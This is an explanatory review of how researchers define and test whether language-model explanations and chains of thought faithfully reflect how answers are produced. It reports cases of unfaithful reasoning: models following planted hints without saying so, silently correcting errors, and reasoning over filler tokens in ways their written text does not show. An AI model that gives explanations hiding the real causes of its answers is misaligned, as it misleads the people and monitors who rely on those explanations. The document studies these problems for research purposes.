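# Operational definitions of explanation faithfulness and where they disagree

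## What a faithful explanation is, and why it has to be measured indirectly

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a model answers a question, it often also gives an explanation, which is its account of why it produced that answer. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. It matters when someone uses the explanation to decide whether to rely on the answer, as a doctor might with a suggested diagnosis.

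A chain of thought (CoT) is an explanation in the form of reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

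A post-hoc explanation is given after the answer. When asked how it worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Anthropic's language model Claude describes the method children learn at school, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports this reply, but when the researchers inspected the model's internals, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit.

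Whether an explanation could have caused the answer depends on which the model wrote first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explains that a model writes a post-hoc explanation from the question and the answer it has already given, whereas a model answering after a CoT works from the question and the CoT. A post-hoc explanation therefore cannot have caused the answer. A CoT may have, but the model can also answer directly from the question without using the CoT. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt (the text the user supplies) to the answer.

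### Faithful, plausible, correct

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge, because it offers no reason to doubt it.

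*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), gives two extreme cases in which an explanation is either faithful or plausible but not both. A printout of all the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes, would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If one instead asked readers which features they would use themselves and returned their answers as the explanation, they would find it entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

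An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the important words in the input, but instead highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with the better-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlighted words played no part in any of the model's decisions.

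Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can answer wrongly and still give an accurate account of how it reached that answer. If a model miscalculates the triangle's third side as 16 cm and so gets a perimeter of 33 cm, a CoT that includes the miscalculation is still faithful. Clinicians worry more about the reverse case, where the answer is right but the reason is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compares this to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams but misdiagnoses the patient whose diagnosis depends on a detail of the heart trace.

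Bolla and colleagues gave six models 150 medical exam questions, then deleted the clinical concepts each model had cited, one at a time. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts, and less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). The other concepts may still have influenced the answer, because a diagnosis that rests on four findings can stay the same when any one of them is removed, and easy questions probably contain more such overlap. But these results do rule out using accuracy as a stand-in for faithfulness.

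### Why there is no answer key

We can't test an explanation's faithfulness against a reference, the way we can test a spelling checker against a dictionary. According to Anthropic, a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, following strategies that it acquired in training and that no programmer wrote down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's internal states as "lists of raw numbers". None of these numbers has a label such as "the patient's age", let alone "the reason for the answer".

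Researchers have to supply the labels themselves, and even a correct label does not show that the model uses the information it encodes. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and number of words in a task where neither was relevant to the answer.

The inside of a model is at least partly readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons, the small computing units that many researchers had thought too tangled to study singly, respond sparsely and predictably and fit short descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates internal states into sentences. Its training rewards sentences from which a second model can reconstruct the original state, but does not directly reward faithfulness, so the translations also need checking.

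Describing a model's parts also falls well short of explaining why it gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anthropic's 2025 method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed some hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, towards work that could be used for safety sooner. Lindsey also reported that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves more of the process out of any text a reader could inspect.

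Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead.

A faithful explanation doesn't have to be a complete transcript of the computation. Barez and colleagues ask that it be a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified picture that keeps the factors that mattered and the relations between them. Ordinary prose can meet this standard, but the standard leaves open how much simplification is too much. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers a practical answer, which is that an explanation needs enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. Others answer differently, and each answer leads to a different operational definition,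 which specifies what to measure and what result counts as faithful.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests that existed in 2020 and found no agreed definition of faithfulness behind them, but they did find three assumptions, usually unstated.

Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. An explanation is also unfaithful if following it leads to a different decision from the model's. Lyu and colleagues object that computer science has many counterexamples. Sorting programs return the same ordered list for every input by quite different procedures, so they should receive different explanations. Similarly, one can add 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 or by combining an estimate with a last digit,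 and both methods give 95.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, explanations that differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs count as unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in the length of the fur. A model may recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears, so two different explanations would both be right. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that nobody can say in advance which inputs are similar for a language model, because deleting a comma sometimes changes the answer.

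The linearity assumption says that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies a popular test in which researchers erase the words that an explanation marks as important and expect the model's answer to change. Jacovi and Goldberg recorded this assumption without endorsing it. It fails for phrases such as "not bad", where neither word contributes on its own. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that language models may go on predicting a sentiment after an experimenter has removed every word that expresses one. The explanation may have been wrong about those words, or the model may have used them when they were present and relied on patterns learned in training when they were not.

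Herrewijnen and colleagues also raise a deeper objection to the model assumption than the sorting example. The same model, given the same input twice, can return two different answers with two different explanations. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains why. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the program should always pick the most probable token, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) warns that hardware effects can produce different results even then.

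Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. Two runs do the same computation until the answer is sampled, but one outputs A and the other B. The model assumption then implies that the runs used different reasoning processes, when they used the same one. Treating the probabilities as the prediction, instead of the sampled token, fixes this for short answers. The fix is harder to apply to a CoT because sampling happens throughout the reasoning, so two runs may really reason differently, and estimating the distribution of answers takes many runs.

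The variation can be large. Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, gave the same answer in 96% of runs, yet the concepts it cited in two runs overlapped by only about 7% on average. Some of that gap may come from different wordings of the same concept. Averages over many questions can still be stable. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of tasks each had a success rate close to 96%. The objection therefore applies most strongly to verdicts about a single explanation from a single run.

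Because all such tests are weak, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness by degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that for some input it will not match that reasoning. Researchers who look for a counterexample will find one, and the literature was filling up with them. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They suggested grading faithfulness either for each model and task (a method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering) or for each region of the input space, down to the single case, so that researchers could say when a method is faithful enough to use. They left the construction of such a scale to others, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the operational details remained under-specified.

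### Interventions, counterfactuals and four definitions

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so they change something and check how the answer responds. This change is called an intervention. When they change the input, the altered version is called a counterfactual, and it differs from the original only in chosen respects. Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with two heart patients whose descriptions match except for age. If the model's answer changes, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Comparing ordinary old and young patients would show much less, because they also differ in blood pressure, cholesterol and many other ways.

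Experimenters can also intervene on the written reasoning, for instance by negating one step of a CoT, or on the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found its internal representation of Texas and replaced it with the one for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step and not merely encoding it.

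Random variation complicates every experiment of this kind. If a model answers yes in 70% of runs and no in the other 30%, two runs under identical conditions will give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). One switched answer therefore means little until researchers have measured how often the answer switches across identical runs.

Four operational definitions build on these tools:

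- Under causal dependence, an explanation is faithful if changing or removing it changes the answer.
- Under completeness, an explanation is faithful if it names every factor that influenced the answer.
- Under simulatability, an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.
- Under internal agreement, an explanation is faithful if it matches the computation found inside the model.

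Mayne and colleagues use simulatability as their only criterion. Barez and colleagues want several properties together, including causal dependence, completeness and soundness. By soundness they mean following the standards of correct reasoning, though they concede that a model can itself reason badly. An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* observes that an answer can depend on a CoT that omits something important in the prompt. A post-hoc explanation cannot satisfy causal dependence, since the model has already given its answer, but it may still name every factor that mattered.

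## Choosing the definition that fits the claim

The four definitions can disagree about a one-sentence explanation. Suppose a model checks loan applications for high income, no debts and a favoured postcode, and approves a loan when at least two of the three hold. One applicant has a high income, debts and a favoured postcode. The model approves the loan and gives the explanation "because income is high".

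### One loan decision under four definitions

Suppose the model wrote this explanation after its answer. Deleting the explanation doesn't change the answer, so it fails causal dependence. Changing the applicant's details one at a time tests completeness. The model refuses the loan if the income is low or the postcode is an ordinary one, but still approves it if the debts are paid off. The approval therefore depended on both income and postcode, and the explanation names only one of them.

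For simulatability, an observer has to predict what the model does with other applicants. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight possible applicants, leaving seven besides the original to predict.

| High income | No debts | Favoured postcode | Model's answer | Predicted from "income is high" | Predicted from "income is high and the postcode is favoured" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | approve | (original applicant) | (original applicant) |
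| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | refuse (wrong) |
| no | yes | yes | approve | refuse (wrong) | refuse (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | refuse | approve (wrong) | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

An observer who knows only that the model approved the original applicant, and so guesses "approve" for the other seven, is right on 3. An observer who takes the explanation to mean that the model approves people with high incomes and refuses everyone else is right on 5. The explanation helps, but how much depends on the comparison, because an observer who always guessed "refuse" would be right on 4.

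In the last column, the explanation also includes the postcode. It is now complete, because it includes both factors whose removal flips the answer, but the observer is still right about only 5 applicants. The observer no longer approves the applicant whose only advantage is a high income, but now wrongly refuses the applicant with a high income, no debts and an ordinary postcode. Neither explanation shows that having no debts can replace one of the other conditions, because the original applicant had debts.

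"Two of the three held" does reveal this, and an observer who takes it as the model's rule predicts all seven answers correctly. But a model could give the same answers without counting, by looking each applicant up in a stored table of eight cases. No experiment confined to inputs and answers could distinguish this model from one that counts, yet the explanation would describe counting that never took place. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to match the model's outputs and its intermediate steps to match the model's internal states, layer by layer. In the counting model, a researcher might find an internal state that stands for "two conditions hold", change it to "one condition holds" and see the answer switch to a refusal, but the lookup model has no such state.

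This difference matters to an engineer who wants to make the model stricter, though not to someone who only wants to forecast the bank's decisions. Requiring three conditions instead of two turns three of the four approvals into refusals. If the model counts conditions, the engineer can do this by changing one threshold, but if it uses a table, the engineer has to find and edit three separate entries.

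Suppose the model now writes a CoT before answering and always takes its answer from the last line. For the original applicant it writes "Income is high, so approve". With an ordinary postcode, it would have written "There are debts, so refuse". Changing the last line to "so refuse" produces a refusal, while changing the postcode but keeping the CoT text still produces an approval. The answer therefore depends entirely on the CoT, but the CoT never mentions that the postcode shaped it. This explanation passes causal dependence and fails completeness, whereas the post-hoc sentence naming both income and postcode does the opposite.

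### Whether the text did the work or describes it

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) names the two ideas that the loan example separates. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, and causal faithfulness means that the model's answer depends on the explanation. A post-hoc explanation can have only explanatory faithfulness, which completeness, simulatability and internal agreement are all meant to measure.

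Siegel and colleagues define causal faithfulness as explanatory faithfulness plus dependence. The CoT that hides the postcode would fail this test. They observe that research on CoT has often measured dependence alone. The same CoT passes in that looser sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for a match with the model's internals, so the term may have a much narrower meaning in a paper that reports it than it does in Siegel and colleagues' work.

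Both mismatches occur in real models. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted cues in prompts, such as a professor's opinion, and tracked the model's confidence in its final answer as the CoT went on. In some small models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, CoTs with no acknowledgement of the cue still steered the model towards the answer the cue suggested. In models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, confidence in that answer was high from the start and stayed roughly level, even when the model stated in its CoT that it had used the cue. Lewis-Lim and colleagues acknowledge that level confidence doesn't prove the CoT had no effect on the answer, but the results are evidence against using either kind of faithfulness as a proxy for the other.

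Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring them separately. First, more capable models may solve more tasks without written reasoning, leaving nothing for the answer to depend on. Second, an answer can depend on text in which the model uses words differently from how a reader understands them, either because their use has drifted during training or because the model has come to encode information in them.

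Mayne, Kang and colleagues build on the first of these reasons. They accept that explanations tend to be more faithful when the answer depends on them, but they expect this to help less and less as models do more of their reasoning internally. They conclude that researchers should judge explanations by their accuracy, whether or not the text caused the answer. This is persuasive for an explanation that a doctor reads to check a diagnosis. It is less persuasive for someone who monitors a CoT in the hope that the model cannot complete a harmful task without writing down its plan, because that hope depends on the text causing what the model does.

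### Four desiderata, and whether soundness is one of them

Barez and colleagues set out four desiderata, or required properties, for a CoT that is to count as a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If one can replace a statement with its negation and still get the same answer, the statement is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on some ulterior motive.
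- Completeness: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the conclusion.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as logic or the law.

Completeness requires an explanation to mention every factor that influenced the decision, and relevance requires it to mention only those factors. Without relevance, a model can achieve completeness by padding. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation that repeats the whole input never omits an influential word. In the loan case, such an explanation would list the debts alongside the income and the postcode, although the debts did not help secure the approval. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two requirements by asking that an explanation mention a factor if and only if that factor influenced the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) treats this as a matter of degree,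 so a faithful model often cites concepts with large effects and seldom cites those with negligible ones.

The border between dependence and completeness is less clear. To illustrate a failure of dependence, Barez and colleagues return to their triangle problem and add a false hint to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model copies 32 into its last step and answers 32 cm without mentioning the hint. But if the model takes its answer from that last step, changing the step would change the answer, so the answer does depend on the text. The text omits the hint, just as the loan model's CoT omitted the postcode. Two researchers who agree on the facts of this case could therefore classify it differently, one as a failure of dependence and the other as a failure of completeness.

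Soundness is the most doubtful of the four desiderata. Barez and colleagues call it "not a strict requirement", but contradict this a few lines later by describing all four as "jointly necessary". Their defence of soundness is that people sometimes want a model whose reasoning is sound enough to learn from. That is a good reason to want sound reasoning from a model, but a report of bad reasoning can still be accurate.

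The triangle example shows how little soundness contributes to a definition of faithfulness. The CoT that put the third side at 16 cm and answered 33 cm was unsound but faithful. If the model writes 16 cm and then answers 30 cm, it must have used the correct 13 cm at some point, so the CoT is misleading. Barez and colleagues call this second case silent error correction and list it as a violation of relevance, completeness and soundness. The relevance requirement is enough to catch it, because the stated 16 cm played no part in the answer. Requiring soundness as well adds nothing there, and in the 33 cm case it would wrongly rule out a faithful explanation.

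Requiring soundness can also favour explanations that omit a model's illegal reasons. Suppose the law forbade lenders to consider postcodes, but a lender's model used them anyway. Barez and colleagues count accordance with legal constraints as part of soundness, so "because income is high and the postcode is favoured" would be unsound, while "because income is high" would raise no objection. A regulator would want the model to give the first explanation, because it discloses the use of postcodes.

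Other researchers use different criteria. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) includes soundness, calling a thinking process faithful if it is "procedurally correct" and the final answer depends on it. *RFEval* (2026) replaces correctness with consistency, so that the text must not contradict itself or the answer, and also requires causal influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves soundness out and requires sufficiency, completeness and necessity, where sufficiency means roughly that another model could arrive at the answer from the CoT. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) identifies a problem with the common approach of comparing a model's steps with the correct ones, since a model can write a perfectly correct chain as a post-hoc explanation of an answer it reached in some other way.

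The idea is partly right, because an explanation should do more than mention the right factors. Siegel and colleagues concede that their measure, which checks whether an explanation mentions a word, would not penalise an illogical explanation that contained the right words. For example, "Approved despite the favoured postcode" mentions the postcode but gets its role backwards. Barez and colleagues ask for a causal abstraction, which already rules out this error because it has to get the relations between factors right. Someone can check that an explanation is accurate about the model without deciding whether the model reasoned well, so soundness is better reported separately, as a property of the reasoning.

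### What the explanation claims

Even "because income is high" can mean more than one thing. It may mean that the model would have refused this applicant without the high income, which is true. It may also mean that a high income is enough for approval, which is false, since the model refuses an applicant who has a high income but nothing else in their favor.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, see this ambiguity as the main source of conflict between measures. They argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that one can only assess the accuracy of a definite claim. For the explanations they study, which score or select parts of the input, each measure specifies what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. The general requirement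 of faithfulness leaves all three choices open, so two measures can disagree without either being defective. Explanations in ordinary prose leave at least as much open. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) similarly describes differing faithfulness scores as measurements of distinct constructs that share a label.

If the requirement doesn't settle these choices, they have to depend on how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a lender must disclose its principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful.

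These rules amount to a limited form of completeness, because the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The rules don't require an account of the computation, and causal dependence is irrelevant because the lender writes the notice after the decision. For example, the model refuses the applicant with a high income, debts and an ordinary postcode, who would have got the loan with either no debts or a favoured postcode. A notice that gives only the debts is accurate, but it omits the postcode, which matters most to anyone looking for the discrimination these notices are partly meant to discourage.

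Choosing completeness still leaves open what counts as a principal reason when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a higher score means a greater risk of default:

- A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points, but neither adds anything alone.
- Missed payments add 3 points.
- Recent credit inquiries add 2.5 points.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for writing notices. It splits a joint effect among the factors that produce it, so credit history and credit use get 2 points each, and a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries instead. Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that entry was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

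Changing one factor at a time isn't a general solution either. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes the penalty to neither. The loan model has the same problem with an applicant who meets all three conditions. It still approves the loan if a tester removes any one condition, so the tester would find no factor that mattered, and an explanation that named no factors would count as complete.

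Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule for interactions, but they favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified rather than with an ideal borrower, because a notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it and should show the applicant where the application fell short.

### From the claim to the test

The choice of definition thus begins with the sentence that someone wants to be able to assert about an explanation.

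| Claim to be made | Definition | Tests that assume it | Access required | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This text produced the answer | Causal dependence | Delete, shorten or alter the CoT and see whether the answer changes | The ability to edit a CoT and have the model answer from it | That the text mentions everything that shaped it, or that the answer changed because of the meaning of the edit and not because the edited text was unnatural |
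| Nothing important was left out | Completeness | Plant a hint and look for it in the explanation; compare the stated factors with the measured effect of each factor | The ability to change the prompt, and to read the answers and explanations | That no untested factor mattered, or that the stated steps did any work |
| I can predict the model | Simulatability | Have an observer predict answers to related inputs, with and without the explanation | Inputs, answers and explanations | That each single explanation is accurate, or that the model computes its answers in the way described |
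| This is how it computes the answer | Internal agreement | Find the internal states that correspond to the stated steps, alter them and see whether the answer changes | The model's weights and internal states | That no other pathway contributed, or that the match holds for other inputs |

The requirements in the access column often limit what a person can honestly claim. Someone who can only prompt a commercial model and read its replies cannot establish the last claim. Barez and colleagues make the same point about latent shortcuts, such as memorised patterns that let a model bypass the reasoning it writes down. The CoT can be coherent even when the model takes such a shortcut, so they think only methods that look inside the model will detect it.

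A failed test also means less than it may seem to if it doesn't test what was claimed. If a bank promises only that its explanations let customers anticipate decisions, finding that deleting an explanation leaves the answer unchanged does not refute that promise. Researchers also disagree about whether an omission alone makes an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that it may only make the explanation incomplete.

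Many everyday claims span several rows. A bank that shows customers a CoT as "the reasoning behind our decision" implies both that the text produced the answer and that it left out nothing important. The CoT that left out the postcode would pass a test of the first claim, but the bank's statement would still be false because of the omission.

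## Testing whether the answer depends on the explanation

If a bank says that a chain of thought produced its decision, one can test this claim by changing the chain of thought and seeing whether the decision changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced four such interventions, which researchers still use.

### Four interventions on a chain of thought

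One of their questions says that 30% of an imaginary people own a television, that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what percentage of the whole people own at least four. The model writes a CoT in which it multiplies 0.3 by 0.24, then chooses 7.2% from five options. The researchers alter such CoTs in four ways:

- Early answering: they cut the CoT off after each sentence in turn, starting with no CoT at all, and make the model answer from what is left. The result counts as faithful if the answer differs from the original one. If the model chooses 7.2% from the start, the reasoning made no difference.
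- Adding mistakes: a second language model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the first model continues from there. When 24% became 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. A changed answer counts as faithful.
- Paraphrasing: a language model that has not seen the question rewords the beginning of the CoT, and the first model continues. Here the faithful result is that accuracy stays the same. A drop would suggest that the original wording carried information hidden from human readers.
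- Filler: they replace the whole CoT with rows of dots of various lengths. The faithful result is that the dots give no better accuracy than having no CoT. If they helped, the model might be using the extra tokens for computation that it never writes down.

Later researchers have changed some of these criteria. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the CoT with a single "..." and counts the original CoT as faithful if the answer changes. This test compares the dots with the original CoT, whereas Lanham and colleagues compared dots with no CoT, so two "filler" scores may not measure the same thing.

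Lanham and colleagues summarise early answering in one number, the area over the curve (AOC). Suppose a model writes CoTs of four sentences. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 sentences, it gives its eventual answer in 40%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of cases. If one plots these percentages against the fraction of the CoT shown and joins the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.70, so the AOC is 0.30. A model that always gives its eventual answer from the start scores 0. The researchers calculate the AOC for each CoT length and average the results, giving common lengths more weight.

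The highest possible score is below 1, because a model can match its final answer by luck. With five answer options and a four-sentence explanation, a model that guesses at random before reading the last sentence matches 20% of the time up to that point, and scores 0.70.

### What the tests found in 2023 and since

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters (another word for weights) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Five of the eight show the range of results:

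| Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

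Having the CoT changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets with the lowest scores. How much the model's answers depended on the CoT did not track how much the CoT improved accuracy. Dependence was second highest on LogiQA, where the CoT barely improved accuracy. Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, and the dots did not improve it.

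Model size also affected how much the answer depended on the CoT. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a CoT more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, answers depended less on the CoT as models grew and as the problems became easier.

The filler result no longer holds for recent models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics without a CoT rose from 45% to 51% with filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* found that two other models carried out multi-step reasoning over filler tokens.

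Researchers still use truncation, but they often measure the probability of the original answer instead of checking whether the answer changes. This detects a fall from 95% to 60% even if the model still prefers that answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that the probability of the final answer rose in nearly all models as they received more of the CoT, and interpreted this as evidence that the models were using it.

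An answer can depend on only part of a CoT, and a single score for the whole CoT doesn't show which part. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a CoT after which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b already gives its final answer. Corrupting numbers at a rate of 20% before that point left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the same corruption came after it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) likewise found, across nine models, that the text often continues after the answer has settled.

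### Text in the prompt and knowledge in the parameters

Deleting a fact from a CoT doesn't remove it from the model's parameters. For example, a model asked whether a steel spoon conducts electricity might write "Steel is a metal, and metals conduct electricity". If a tester removes the second half, the model can still answer yes because it learned the fact in training. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes contextual faithfulness, where the answer depends on the text in the model's context, from parametric faithfulness, where the text corresponds to what the model draws from its parameters.

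To test the second, they make the model unlearn a step. They split the CoT into sentences and, for each sentence separately, adjust some of the model's weights to make its content words less probable. Then they ask the altered model the original question without a CoT. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, they count the CoT as faithful.

A model might also change its answer because it is damaged, so the test needs controls. Tutek and colleagues found that the probability of the target sentence fell by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset, while 95% to over 99% of answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same. Scores on a general knowledge exam hardly changed.

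Across four small models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer more often than adding a mistake did in 12 of the 16 combinations. For LLaMA-3-8B on hard school science questions, unlearning changed 40% of answers and mistakes changed 16%. The largest exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22% and mistakes changed 50%. Unlearning also reduced the probability of the target sentences least in this combination, so the low figure may reflect a weak intervention. Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound for this reason, and because a model may have another route to the same answer. A higher rate doesn't show that a test is more accurate; that would require checking the test on explanations whose faithfulness is known.

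The two kinds of test work best on different problems. Tutek and colleagues only use questions that the model answers the same way with and without a CoT, because otherwise they couldn't assume that it reasons the same way in both cases. The model is least likely to need the written text on those questions. A model adding sixteen numbers may depend heavily on the subtotals it has written, but there is no stored fact to unlearn. Passing the unlearning test therefore supports the claim that an explanation states knowledge the model used, but doesn't show that writing it down produced the answer.

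### Requiring consistency as well as influence

*RFEval* requires both causal influence and consistency. An output is consistent if it changes stance only when it explains why. The researchers place a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful if its output is consistent both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changes either the stance of its reasoning or its answer. They leave out cases where the model's stance already matched the flawed argument, because they would expect no change.

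In the triangle problem, for example, the model normally finds a third side of 13 cm and gives a perimeter of 30 cm. The inserted argument has a third side of 16 cm and a perimeter of 33 cm.

| How the model continues | Consistent? | Did a stance change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 16 cm and answers 33 cm | yes | yes | faithful |
| Reasons towards 33 cm, then answers 30 cm without comment | no | yes | unfaithful |
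| Points out that 16 cm is wrong, recalculates and answers 30 cm | yes | no | unfaithful |

The last verdict follows from the published formula, but it is hard to defend, because the model generated text identifying the flaw in the argument and then answered accordingly. A low score can therefore result partly from good behaviour.

Twelve models with public weights, tested on a benchmark of 7,186 problems, were unfaithful in 49.7% of the cases that counted. Faithfulness scores ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Most failures were of consistency after the insertion, so the dubious verdict probably accounts for a minority of them. Scores were lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). The researchers suggest that a model must correct a mathematical error to reach the right answer, which makes silent correction more likely, whereas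 a legal argument can often support either conclusion.

Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. The researchers note that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly rewards the format and the correct answer, but not agreement between the two. They could not run the same test reliably on commercial models, because providers often prevent users from editing the reasoning. When they put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, models often treated it as the user's.

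### Measuring the flow of information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes measures of sufficiency, completeness and necessity that don't require rewriting the text. It measures sufficiency by how uncertain a separate reference model is about the answer, given the CoT. The CoT is complete if the prompt adds no information about the answer once the CoT is known, and necessary if the answer causally depends on it.

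A model uses earlier tokens through attention, and researchers can mask (block) chosen attention connections. They can mask either the prompt or the CoT when the model computes its answer, so that it has only the other to work from. They then compare the resulting answer probabilities with the normal ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible answers, where *p* is the normal probability and *q* is the probability under masking. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

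Suppose the loan model normally has a 90% probability of approving an application. Masking the CoT lowers this to 60%, a divergence of 0.23. Masking the prompt instead lowers it to 88%, a divergence of 0.002. The answer seems to depend on the CoT and very little on the prompt directly, so the CoT does well on both necessity and completeness.

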